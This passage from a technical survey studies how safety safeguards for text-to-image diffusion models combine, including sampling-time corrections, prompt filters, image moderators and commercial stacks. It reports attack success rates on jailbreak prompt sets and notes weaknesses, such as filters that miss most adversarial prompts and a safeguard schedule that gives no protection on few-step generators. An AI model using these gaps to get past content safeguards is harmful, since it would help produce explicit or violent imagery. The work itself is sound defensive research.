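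A more direct check would run SLD on an unlearned model but take the negative direction from a copy of the original denoiser, which still responds to the words for the erased concept. If the proposed cause is right, SLD should recover most of its usual effect without any learned embedding. This setup would require a second denoiser in memory and extra computation at every step. It would also suit only a hosted service, because publishing the original denoiser alongside the edited one would let users generate the erased content.

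## Adding corrections during sampling to an existing safeguard

SLD computes its correction from the denoiser's own predictions, so it can become less effective once another safeguard has changed the denoiser. Several newer modules also act during sampling but instead use CLIP, a nudity detector or a collection of unsafe pictures to define harm. Their developers often present them as additions to an existing safeguard.

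Adding a correction during sampling might help even when the denoiser is unmodified. Ordinary negative prompting pushes the image away from an unwanted description in proportion to the gap between the prediction for the user's prompt and the prediction for that description. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) points out that this gap nearly vanishes for some adversarial prompts. Raising the guidance scale then has little effect, because it multiplies a gap that is close to zero.

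Because ordinary classifiers cannot judge noisy, half-finished images, these modules usually estimate the finished image at each step. If $\epsilon$ is the noise that the denoiser predicts in the grid $z_t$, the estimate is

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ measures how much of the clean signal remains at step $t$. The estimate is vague at first and sharpens as sampling goes on.

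### Moving the latent with CLIP

Ahn, Yoon and Baik (2026), in *EGLOCE*, decode this estimate into an image and compute its CLIP embedding $I$. They compare $I$ with the embedding of the unwanted concept, $T_c$, and with that of the user's prompt, $T_p$, and then adjust the latent grid:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \nabla_{z_t}\left[\lambda_{\text{rep}}\cos(I, T_c) - \lambda_{\text{ret}}\cos(I, T_p)\right]$$

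The first term pushes the image away from the concept, and the second keeps it close to the prompt. Their default weights are 10 and 5. EGLOCE repeats the update three times per step because a single large move could overshoot or leave visible distortions. In a 50-step run, the updates start after the first 10 or 15 steps and stop with about 20 left.

The two terms can work against each other, because a prompt that asks for nudity pulls the image back towards nudity. When Ahn and colleagues removed the second term from a pairing with SAFREE, attack success on P4D fell from 36.0% to 32.7%, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions also fell, from 31.4 to 30.4.

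Ahn and colleagues added EGLOCE to the safeguards ESD, SLD, SAFREE and RECE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE erases a concept by calculating new weights from a formula instead of training the model. The table gives attack success rates for nudity in percent, without and with EGLOCE, followed by FID and CLIP score on COCO captions.

| Safeguard | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
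|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 23.4 → 20.9 | 58.3 → 58.9 | 29.1 → 22.8 | 40.6 → 41.7 | 29.6 → 21.8 | 13.77 → 13.74 | 30.43 → 31.40 |
| SLD | 39.6 → 37.4 | 92.0 → 90.0 | 55.7 → 51.9 | 91.2 → 89.2 | 57.0 → 57.0 | 18.77 → 17.40 | 30.79 → 31.56 |
| RECE | 14.1 → 9.2 | 42.7 → 31.3 | 12.7 → 2.5 | 55.7 → 48.9 | 14.8 → 12.0 | 15.07 → 13.65 | 30.95 → 31.56 |
| SAFREE | 10.6 → 8.4 | 40.0 → 36.0 | 16.5 → 12.7 | 52.9 → 49.6 | 21.1 → 17.6 | 17.12 → 16.26 | 30.90 → 31.60 |

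EGLOCE improved results in 17 of the 20 safety comparisons in Ahn and colleagues' table, though they write that it "consistently improves all evaluation metrics". One comparison was a tie, and two were slightly worse, both with ESD. Those two losses, about one prompt in 150 on P4D and 11 in 1,000 on MMA-Diffusion, are small enough to be chance.

The gain depends heavily on the partner safeguard. On Ring-A-Bell, EGLOCE removed 80% of the failures left by RECE, about 23% of those left by ESD or SAFREE, and 7% of those left by SLD. The paper gives no results for EGLOCE alone, so readers cannot calculate interaction ratios, but such different fractions suggest that its effect is not independent of the partner. This may be because EGLOCE makes small changes, which are enough when the partner has almost removed the nudity but not when the image is still explicit. The 80% figure is uncertain because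 it may rest on very few failures. The reported rates fit a set of 79 prompts, in which case failures fell from ten to two.

In the supplement, the default pairing with SAFREE has attack success of 39.7% on P4D and 52.9% on MMA-Diffusion, nearly identical to the main table's figures for SAFREE alone. One of the tables must contain an error. Ahn and colleagues also replaced a partner's sampler when it was incompatible with EGLOCE, so some of the changes in the main table may come from the new sampler.

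EGLOCE can also lower CLIP similarity without visibly changing the picture, which Ahn and colleagues acknowledge as a failure. Ho and Salimans had the same worry about classifier guidance. EGLOCE also optimises CLIP similarity to the prompt, so its higher CLIP scores are weak evidence of better images. EGLOCE added little for artistic styles. When it was combined with ESD, a judge recognised Van Gogh's style in 25% of images, compared with 20% for ESD alone. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's poor sensitivity to brushwork and texture.

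### Steering away from unsafe pictures

*Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced Safe Denoiser, which defines harm by a set of example pictures. At each active step it corrects the estimate of the finished image:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{safe}} = \hat{x} + \beta\,(\hat{x} - \hat{x}_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the generator's estimate, and $\hat{x}_{\text{unsafe}}$ is an average of the unsafe pictures, giving more weight to those likely to produce the current noisy image when noise is added. The factor $\beta$ grows with the probability that the image is heading towards the unsafe set. Safe Denoiser makes this correction only in the first 22% of sampling, when the coarse structure forms.

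Safety-Guided Flow, or SGF, generalises the idea. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, measure how far the current image $x$ is from $N$ unsafe pictures $y_i$ and move it in the direction that increases this distance fastest:

$$\nabla E(x) = \frac{2}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}\,(x-y_i)$$

Each unsafe picture pushes the image directly away from itself. Because of the exponential factor, pictures much further than $\sigma$ from the image contribute almost nothing. Safe Denoiser's correction has the same form, up to a scaling factor.

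*Safety-Guided Flow* also gives a mathematical argument for acting early. If the total amount of correction before some deadline is fixed, moving part of it to an earlier step strengthens the guarantee that the image will be safely outside the unsafe region by then. The proof assumes that, near the region's edge, the correction points outwards and the generator's own movement is weak. The paper describes the second as a strong assumption. In a two-dimensional toy example, stopping the correction early brought samples closer to the desired distribution than running it throughout (a distance of 0.94 against 1.01).

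### Choosing a correction at each step

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) notes that safeguards such as SLD use a single description of unsafe content to define what to avoid, help detect it, supply the correction and determine when the correction stops. This can go wrong when the harmful and harmless parts of a picture are hard to separate.

The paper's module, DSC, makes these decisions separately at each step. It considers two additional corrections, one that directly suppresses the unsafe content and a milder one that protects the rest of the prompt. For each, it calculates how closely the correction matches the evidence of harm and how much it overlaps with the direction that preserves the prompt:

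$$\text{overlap} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}\right)$$

where $g$ is the suppressing direction and $h$ the preserving one. DSC rejects a correction if the overlap is too large, if it fits the harmless content poorly, or if it covers too little of the image or prompt. It then applies the remaining correction that best matches the evidence of harm. If it rejects both, the original safeguard's step stands. A further setting reduces the added correction when it is time to return to the original safeguard.

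The paper tests DSC and SGF as additions to SLD and SAFREE. The first three columns give attack success for nudity in percent.

| Safeguards | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 80.9 | 96.2 | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| SLD | 48.1 | 62.9 | 88.1 | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| SLD + SGF | 22.8 | 35.3 | 29.7 | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| SLD + DSC | 8.9 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 32.68 | 28.65 |
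| SAFREE | 27.8 | 35.3 | 60.1 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE + SGF | 5.1 | 16.4 | 42.3 | 23.73 | 30.36 |
| SAFREE + DSC | 2.5 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 20.95 | 30.36 |

Both additions helped on every set, and DSC helped more. The gains on SLD were especially large. SGF cut SLD's failures on MMA-Diffusion by about two-thirds, whereas EGLOCE barely reduced them in Ahn and colleagues' experiment. All four pairings lowered the CLIP score, although three improved FID.

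An interaction ratio for DSC would make no sense, because DSC needs another safeguard's signals and cannot run alone. A stronger setting of SLD might have done as well, but the comparison includes only one setting.

### A less favourable retest

Kil and colleagues tested Safe Denoiser and SGF on top of SAFREE for comparison with their own method. The table gives failure rates for nudity in percent. An image counts as a failure if it is explicit or ignores the prompt, so these rates are not comparable with those in the previous table.

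| Prompt set | SAFREE | SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | SAFREE + SGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 12.7 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 16.5 | 19.0 | 15.2 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 24.6 | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| P4D | 29.1 | 29.1 | 29.8 |

Adding Safe Denoiser improved results on one prompt set, made them slightly worse on two and made no difference on the fourth. SGF did a little better. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. On Ring-A-Bell, for example, Safe Denoiser did worse by two prompts out of 79.

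The difference from the results in *Decoupled Safety Control* is too large to dismiss in the same way. In that paper, SGF removed 82% of SAFREE's failures on Ring-A-Bell and 30% on MMA-Diffusion, compared with 8% and 9% in the retest. The retest does not refute the earlier result, because the two studies graded the images differently and may have used different settings, but operators should not count on the larger gains.

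The results were also uneven for other kinds of harm. Kil and colleagues used 60 prompts from I2P for each of seven categories and set up the safeguards separately for each category. With SAFREE alone, an average of 54.5% of images were acceptable. Adding Safe Denoiser raised this to 57.6%, but adding SGF lowered it to 49.5%. The largest falls with SGF were for harassment (from 28.3% to 15.0%), shocking images (from 81.7% to 70.0%) and violence (from 73.3% to 61.7%). On Stable Diffusion 3, both additions lowered SAFREE's average for the I2P prompts, from 47.9% to 43.1% with Safe Denoiser and to 45.0% with SGF.

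### Correcting the text while the image forms

Safe Text Embedding Guidance, or STG, from Na and colleagues, blurs the line between text-side and sampling-side safeguards. A classifier examines the estimate of the finished image, but its signal changes the prompt embedding $c$:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat{z}_0)$$

The function $g$ gives a higher score to safer images, and $\rho$ sets the size of the correction to the embedding. For nudity, $g$ is based on NudeNet's confidence score for exposed body parts. For violence, it is based on the CLIP similarity between the image and a violent description. The denoiser then predicts the noise again, this time with the corrected embedding.

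Na and colleagues show that, for small $\rho$, this amounts to adding a term to the sampling direction. The term depends on the classifier and on how the prompt affects the denoiser's output. STG can therefore make only changes that some prompt embedding could produce, which should keep the result closer to a normal image.

When Na and colleagues used the same kind of classifier signal to move the latent grid directly, FID on ordinary captions was 26.9 and the CLIP score was 30.0. STG did better on both, with 22.0 and 31.1. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* similarly found that guiding the image with NudeNet reduced attack success but substantially damaged quality. Na and colleagues also found that STG worked better than the other training-free safeguards they tried adding to DUO's unlearned models.

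Nguyen and Patel (2025), in *CGCE*, also correct the embedding with a classifier's gradient, but their classifier examines only the text. They trained it on 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a nude girl" and "a photo of a girl". If it gives a prompt more than a 50% chance of containing the unwanted concept, CGCE repeatedly changes the embedding $e$:

$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\,\frac{\lVert e\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\,g, \qquad g = s \odot \nabla_e f(e)$$

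Here $f$ is the classifier's probability, and $s$ gives more weight to the tokens most closely related to the concept. The ratio of lengths keeps the change proportional to the size of the embedding, and $\eta$ sets the step size. One or two rounds are usually enough, and all of them happen before sampling begins. CGCE is thus a text-side safeguard whose method resembles STG's.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, CGCE cut attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 97.2% to 3.9%, while the CLIP score fell only from 31.3 to 31.0. Its classifier wrongly flagged 7% of ordinary captions with CLIP as the text encoder and 11% with T5. Nguyen and Patel showed that CGCE works with many generators, but they tested it without other safeguards, so their results don't show whether it stacks. STG and CGCE might miss different prompts, because STG's classifier checks the image and CGCE's checks the text. But both methods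 change the same embedding, so each could also partly reverse the other's changes.

Nguyen and Patel also found that SAFREE already combines two safeguards on Stable Diffusion 3, because its implementation there adds a negative prompt to its text projection. Attack success on P4D was 69.9% without a safeguard, 60.3% with the text projection alone and 41.2% with both. On MMA-Diffusion the rates were 25.2%, 21.6% and 5.9%. Much of SAFREE's apparent success on that generator therefore depends on the negative prompt. The standard version of Flux does not support negative prompts, and SAFREE lowered attack success on Ring-A-Bell there only from 97.2% to 87.9%.

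### Corrections that point in different directions

When two modules correct the same sampling step, their changes add together, and any parts that point in opposite directions cancel out. The clearest evidence comes from a single module with several kinds of harm to avoid. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave SLD different unsafe descriptions on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and measured the percentage of harmful images.

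| SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SLD off) | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

On sexual prompts, steering away from hate led to a higher failure rate than using no guidance. Steering away from all seven categories at once led to a lower failure rate than no guidance, but one about 15 times as high as using the sexual description alone.

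Xiang and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the directions for two categories can conflict, so moving away from one kind of harm means moving towards another. Second, when SLD combines many categories in one description, their directions partly cancel. In a simplified case where the seven directions are at right angles to each other and the combined direction is their average, only a seventh of the original push remains in the direction that a sexual prompt requires. SLD's default description also lists many kinds of harm, which may partly explain its poor results in tests of nudity.

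The interference was weaker for violent prompts. Every description in the table reduced the failure rate on these prompts, and only the description of violence reduced it more than the combined description did. An operator therefore cannot assume that adding a category always hurts, or that its effect is the same for every kind of harm.

SAFREE had a similar problem in the experiment by Kil and colleagues. Its average safety rate fell from 54.5% when it targeted one category at a time to 41.9% when it targeted all seven together. For shocking images, the rate fell from 81.7% to 25.0%. Adding Safe Denoiser to the seven-category version raised the average to 50.0%, and adding SGF instead raised it to 47.4%. Both additions helped more there than when SAFREE targeted a single category.

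One remedy is to apply only the relevant correction. Xiang and colleagues' method compares the prompt's direction with each category's direction at every step and steers away only from the closest match. They report that it lowers the rate of harmful images by up to 15.4% compared with existing methods, and it can be added to either SLD or SAFREE. Kil and colleagues instead divide the image into regions and apply only one kind of correction to each. Their average fell only from 73.6% to 73.1% when they targeted all seven categories.

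### Corrections at the wrong time

Developers disagree about when to intervene. Safe Denoiser and SGF intervene mainly in about the first fifth of sampling. *SP-Guard* (2025) also favours strong guidance early, because the prompt mainly influences the early steps, and weaker guidance later to protect image quality. But *VSF* (2025) describes work by Ban and colleagues in which an early negative prompt could produce the unwanted content. They got better results by applying the prompt later, once there was unwanted content to cancel.

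EGLOCE also begins its corrections late in sampling. When Ahn and colleagues applied it at earlier steps alongside SAFREE, attack success on P4D fell to 25.8%, but some images became severely distorted. They attribute much of the apparent safety gain to this distortion.

These findings do not necessarily contradict one another, because the modules use different signals. A set of unsafe pictures can help determine the broad composition while the image is still vague. CLIP's gradient seems less reliable at that stage, and a negative prompt may have nothing to act on yet. So there may be no single best period for every correction.

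Applying a correction at every sampling step can make it less effective. The method by Kil and colleagues normally acts only once the image starts to move towards the unwanted concept. When they made it act at every step, its average safety rate fell from 73.6% to 63.8%, and its CLIP score also fell.

In a stack, a schedule that works for one module alone may be wrong after another module has changed the image. Different schedules could also be an advantage. In a 50-step run, SGF would act mainly in the first 10 steps and EGLOCE after that, so the two would rarely correct the same step. Ahn and colleagues did not test this pair.

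### Generators with only a few steps

Many newer generators need far fewer than 50 steps. They use flow matching, which trains the network to predict a velocity, the direction and speed at which noise should move towards an image. The resulting path is nearly straight, so the sampler can take large steps. MeanFlow extends this method by predicting the average velocity over a longer stretch of the path, and can produce an image in four steps.

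Sampling in only a few steps leaves little room for gradual correction. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (Choi and Yoon, 2026) notes that SGF's original schedule covers the first 20% of sampling, which contains no active step in a four-step run. An operator could therefore install SGF correctly and get no protection from it. Choi and Yoon instead applied SGF throughout sampling and adjusted its strength.

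Another difficulty with SGF is that its published code adds fresh random noise after each correction. A long run has time to remove this noise, but in an eight-step run on a smaller version of Flux, it raised attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 64.6% without a safeguard to 81.0% with one version of the code and 72.2% with another. A version that added no fresh noise lowered it to 60.8%.

Choi and Yoon also combined STG and SGF with two text-side safeguards, SAFREE and Semantic Surgery, which subtracts unwanted concepts from the prompt embedding. They report results for each module alone and for the pairs, which is enough to calculate interaction ratios. The table shows attack success for nudity on the four-step MeanFlow generator, with the ratios in brackets.

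| Prompt set | Sampling module | No text module | SAFREE | Semantic Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | None | 70.9 | 57.0 | 50.6 |
| Ring-A-Bell | STG | 67.1 | 51.9 (0.96) | 65.8 (1.4) |
| Ring-A-Bell | SGF | 65.8 | 54.4 (1.03) | 67.1 (1.4) |
| MMA-Diffusion | None | 41.7 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| MMA-Diffusion | STG | 40.3 | 32.5 (0.99) | 39.8 (0.99) |
| MMA-Diffusion | SGF | 33.0 | 27.0 (1.00) | 34.7 (1.06) |

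The pairs with SAFREE behave almost exactly as independent safeguards would, but they still fail often because each module is weak on this generator. The pairs with Semantic Surgery do worse. On Ring-A-Bell, adding either sampling module to Semantic Surgery raised attack success by about 15 percentage points.

Choi and Yoon suggest that STG and a text edit can move the embedding in different directions. This cannot fully explain the loss, because SGF does not change the embedding and did just as badly when combined with Semantic Surgery. The loss may also be partly due to chance, since the Ring-A-Bell set has only 79 prompts and the loss does not appear on MMA-Diffusion with STG.

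One pair, STG and SAFREE, did better than expected. On violent Ring-A-Bell prompts with eight-step Flux, STG alone lowered attack success from 82.4% to 48.8%, while SAFREE alone raised it to 87.2%. Together they lowered it to 34.4%, an interaction ratio of 0.67. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.260 to 0.245 on a 0-to-1 scale, a loss that SAFREE also caused by itself.

STG's success in short runs seems to depend on its classifier. Choi and Yoon observed that STG left images unchanged when NudeNet found no nudity in the estimate. Na and colleagues used a CLIP signal for violence and raised defense success from 2% to 80% on LCM, another fast generator, but the images then differed considerably from the originals.

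Choi and Yoon's own module, VESFlow, changes the velocity directly. If $g$ is now a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished image $\bar{x}$ will be unsafe, the correction is

$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\bar{x})}{1-g(\bar{x})}$$

where $t$ runs from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. The first fraction makes the correction strongest at the beginning, and the second makes it stronger when the image is likely to be unsafe. Since the first fraction is infinite at $t=1$, VESFlow caps it. On the four-step generator, it cut attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 70.9% to 15.2%. Skipping the first step raised the figure to 26.6%, and on eight-step Flux skipping it raised attack success from 26.6% to 58.2%. Adding Semantic Surgery to VESFlow brought only small further gains, from 15.2% to 13.9% on MeanFlow and from 26.6% to 22.8% on Flux.

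### Added running time

The cost depends mainly on whether a module has to calculate gradients through large networks. Choi and Yoon measured the time per image on eight-step Flux with each module alone:

| Module | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| SGF | 0.96 |
| VESFlow | 2.16 |
| STG | 3.15 |

VESFlow can first compare the prompt with a list of unsafe words and skip the correction if the match is weak. This reduced its time to 0.96 seconds, but only for prompts that skipped the correction.

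Na and colleagues timed Stable Diffusion 1.4 generating a batch of four images. It took 15.8 seconds without a safeguard, about 23 seconds with SLD or SAFREE, and 24 to 51 seconds with STG, depending on how often STG made corrections. STG also increased memory use from 8 to 45 gigabytes. Using lower numerical precision halved STG's memory use and cut its time to between 14 and 35 seconds, with little effect on safety.

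EGLOCE has to decode the estimated image and calculate CLIP gradients for every update. Three updates at each of about 15 steps add roughly 45 rounds of this work per image. When EGLOCE was paired with SAFREE, raising the updates per step from three to seven lowered attack success on P4D from 36.0% to 26.7%, but it more than doubled the extra work and sometimes left visible artifacts.

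## Prompt filters and image moderators around the generator

Unlike corrections during sampling, prompt filters and output moderators do not alter the image, so operators can add them to a generator with an erased concept or negative guidance without interfering with either safeguard. A prompt filter can stop a request before the generator runs, and an output moderator can catch harmful images that the internal safeguards failed to prevent. However, each layer also refuses some harmless requests.

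### Two error rates in a series of filters

A harmful image reaches the user only if every filter misses it. Let $m_i$ be the share of harmful cases that filter $i$ misses, among those that got past the filters before it. With $n$ filters,

$$P(\text{delivered} \mid \text{harmful}) = m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n$$

A harmless request fails if any one filter rejects it. If $f_i$ is the share of harmless requests that filter $i$ rejects, again among those that reach it,

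$$P(\text{refused} \mid \text{harmless}) = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

Suppose three filters each wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, the stack refuses $1 - 0.98^3$, or 5.9%, of harmless requests. If all three wrongly refuse the same requests, it refuses only 2%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, the stack would wrongly refuse about 59,000 in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

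For harmful images, though, shared mistakes are a weakness, so the filters in an ideal stack would make the same mistakes on harmless requests and different mistakes on harmful ones. Filters that use different evidence may well make different mistakes on both.

Most requests to a public service are harmless, so even a low false-refusal rate blocks many harmless requests. If 1% of requests are harmful and the independent stack catches every one, about 85% of the requests it refuses are still harmless.

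### Coverage matters more than the number of layers

A filter adds nothing against harms it cannot detect. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured several safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the I2P prompts, counting an image as unsafe if NudeNet or Q16 flagged it. The table gives the percentage of unsafe images. "Safety filter" is Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. SafePatch, which the paper introduces, is a trained copy of part of the denoiser and adds a correction to each noise prediction.

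| Category | No safeguard | Safety filter | ESD | SLD | SafePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 23 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Self-harm | 27 | 24 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Hate | 23 | 18 | 18 | 10 | 12 |
| Violence | 32 | 28 | 26 | 14 | 8 |
| Shocking | 37 | 31 | 27 | 20 | 8 |
| Harassment | 20 | 15 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Illegal activity | 23 | 22 | 19 | 8 | 7 |
| Overall | 27 | 21 | 20 | 12 | 7 |

The safety filter removes about two-thirds of the unsafe images for sexual prompts, but only a ninth for self-harm and almost none for illegal activity, as expected given its list of sexual concepts.

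Meng and colleagues did not combine the safeguards, but the independence expectation shows what a pair might achieve. ESD, like the filter, works best on sexual content. Together they would leave about 3.5% of sexual prompts unsafe, but 18% of self-harm prompts. SLD alone leaves 10% of self-harm prompts unsafe, so one broad safeguard would protect better there than two narrow ones. (Differences between the lowest figures mean little, since the classifiers also flag some harmless images.)

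Tests in *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also show the safety checker's narrow coverage. On Ring-A-Bell, 7% of the sexual prompts got past it, compared with 94% of the non-sexual prompts. The I2P figures are harder to interpret, because only 21% of the non-sexual prompts got past the checker, yet it removed just 16% of the harmful content.

### What prompt filters refuse

Qi and colleagues also measured how many harmless captions each prompt filter rejects, using captions from two photo collections, Conceptual Captions and COCO. GuardT2I, which uses a language model to turn the prompt embedding back into readable text before judging it, rejected 73% of the Conceptual Captions set and 48% of the COCO set. The table gives the percentage of harmless captions each filter rejected and the percentage of I2P prompts it missed.

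| Filter | Harmless refused, Conceptual Captions | Harmless refused, COCO | Missed, I2P sexual | Missed, I2P other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 91.0 | 97.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2.0 | 0.2 | 82.0 | 85.2 |
| AWS Comprehend | 4.0 | 1.3 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 29.4 | 35.1 | 25.0 | 47.7 |
| GuardT2I | 72.8 | 47.7 | 25.5 | 33.7 |
| SafeGuider's recogniser | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 1.4 |

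The three commercial filters rarely refuse harmless captions but miss most of the I2P prompts. Some of those misses would do no harm, because not every I2P prompt produces a harmful image. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, about 60% of the sexual prompts produced one.

Stacking these filters cannot fix their weaknesses. OpenAI's filter misses 91% of the sexual prompts and Azure's misses 82%, so at least 73% get past both, however little their errors overlap. Combining the NSFW Text Classifier with GuardT2I would refuse between 48% and 83% of the COCO captions (66% if their errors were independent), which is too many for any ordinary service.

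Much of the apparent sensitivity of GuardT2I and the NSFW Text Classifier comes from these refusals of harmless prompts. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set each filter's threshold so that it refused 5% of harmless prompts. At that setting, GuardT2I caught about 50% of I2P nudity prompts and the text classifier caught 11%. In the test by Qi and colleagues, each caught about 75% of the sexual prompts.

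### Altering a risky prompt instead of refusing it

SafeGuider, built by Qi and colleagues, uses a filter to decide which prompts need repair. This filter, the recogniser, is a small three-layer network that reads one vector from the prompt embedding, the one for the marker that the tokenizer places at the end of the prompt. Qi and colleagues found that this marker gathers information from all the other tokens, and that its vectors for harmless and harmful prompts form separate clusters. They trained the recogniser on about 80% of 19,860 such vectors.

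The recogniser gives each prompt a safety score between 0 and 1. A prompt that scores above 0.5 goes to the denoiser unchanged. For any other prompt, SafeGuider searches for a safer embedding:

1. It removes each token in turn and records how much the safety score changes.
2. It ranks the tokens by that change and tries removing different combinations, keeping the six most promising versions at each stage.
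3. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose end-marker vector still has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original.

The denoiser then generates an image from the altered embedding, so a false alarm makes the image less accurate instead of blocking it. SafeGuider can therefore produce an image for every harmless caption, even though its recogniser wrongly flags 0.15% of those from COCO.

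Tests of SafeGuider's two steps separately show why it needs both. When the recogniser was used alone and every prompt it flagged was refused, only 5.5% of the I2P sexual prompts produced an image. Applying the search to every prompt lowered the CLIP score on COCO captions from 28.41 to 28.29 and raised the average time from 65 to 88 seconds. Applying it only to flagged prompts did not lower the CLIP score, and the average time was 77 seconds.

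Repairing a prompt is less safe than refusing it, however. The full module removed 83% of the nudity detections on the I2P sexual prompts, although its recogniser had flagged almost 95% of the prompts, so some altered prompts must still have produced nudity. An output moderator could catch some of the remaining nudity, but Qi and colleagues did not test that combination. Another safeguard, DiSCO, instead rewrites a prompt after a detector has flagged the image.

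### Filters that read the first sampling steps

Several recent detectors classify an image while it is being generated, after a prompt filter would act but before an output moderator would. IGD classifies the denoiser's predicted noise, Wukong uses the denoiser's internal features, and FlowGuard converts the partly denoised latent into a rough image for a visual classifier.

Li and colleagues introduced CSTI in October 2026. It makes use of the two passes that classifier-free guidance already requires, one with the prompt and one without. At sampling step $t$, CSTI takes the activations of one middle layer from both passes and subtracts them:

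$$D_t = H_t^{p} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

Here $H_t^{p}$ comes from the pass with the prompt and $H_t^{\varnothing}$ from the pass without it. Their difference, $D_t$, shows how the prompt is influencing the image at step $t$. For each channel of the layer, CSTI records the mean and root mean square of $D_t$ across the image. The root mean square measures the size of the effect regardless of sign. CSTI collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, compresses them to 128 values and feeds them to a logistic regression, a simple classifier. Fitting the classifier uses 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones, with no adversarial prompts.

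CSTI sets its threshold from a separate group of harmless prompts. For a new image with risk score $s$, it calculates

$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless prompts scoring at least } s}{1 + \text{number of harmless prompts}}$$

and stops generation if the result is 0.075 or less. In other words, it stops an image whose score would be unusually high for a harmless request. The rule keeps false refusals at or below 7.5% on average, provided that future harmless requests resemble those in the calibration group.

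The next table compares CSTI with six other detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first figure is the percentage of harmful prompts each detector catches, averaged over nudity and violence, when it refuses 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. The second is the percentage of prompts it refuses from OVERT-mini, a set of harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

| Detector | Reads | Harmful caught | Near-miss harmless refused |
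|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW Text Classifier | Prompt | 25.0 | 38.4 |
| Latent Guard | Prompt | 40.3 | 16.4 |
| GuardT2I | Prompt | 40.0 | 32.5 |
| DAG | Sampling steps | 49.3 | 7.8 |
| Wukong | Sampling steps | 84.2 | 20.4 |
| IGD | Sampling steps | 90.8 | 15.8 |
| CSTI | Sampling steps | 94.9 | 5.3 |

CSTI had the highest detection rate in 37 of 40 comparisons across five generators. Its weakest result was 78% on MMA-Diffusion with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The near-miss figures favour CSTI somewhat, because Li and colleagues adapted the trainable detectors to 200 prompts from the same benchmark and left the others at their released settings.

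Combining the three sampling steps reduced false refusals. Detectors that used only step 5, 10 or 15 wrongly refused 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4% of harmless prompts, while CSTI, which combines all three steps, refused 4.2%. As separate filters in series, the three detectors would have refused at least 15.9%. CSTI pools the evidence before making a single decision, so one misleading reading is not enough to stop a request. Operators could pool the scores of separate filters in the same way.

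Stopping an image at step 15 cuts its generation time by 61% to 72%, but the saving across a whole service would be much smaller. If 1% of requests are harmful and CSTI wrongly stops 5% of the rest, it stops about 6% of all requests and saves roughly 4% of total generation time.

Li and colleagues tested only unmodified generators. Their detector, CSTI, has to learn each generator's activations separately, so an operator who adds concept erasure would probably have to refit it. CSTI is also meant to stop risky requests whether or not they would succeed, so on a well-protected generator it may refuse prompts that would have produced a harmless picture. It cannot run on generators that skip the no-prompt pass to save time.

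### Safeguard stacks in deployed products

Commercial services combine many of these layers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes three main safeguards: the chat model can refuse to start image generation, classifiers can block the prompt, and other classifiers and a reasoning model can block the finished image. The generator is not a diffusion model, but filters that use only the prompt and the image can be applied to any type of generator.

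OpenAI scored the stack with and without refusals by the chat model. The table converts these scores into error rates in percent. "Violating" means the system produced an image that violated OpenAI's policies, and "refused" means it refused a request that complied with them.

| Test | Violating, blocking only | Violating, with chat refusals | Refused, blocking only | Refused, with chat refusals |
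|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Automated red-teaming | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Real-world scenarios | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Erotic content, human | 2.9 | 2.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 |
| Erotic content, automated | 1.0 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 14.1 |

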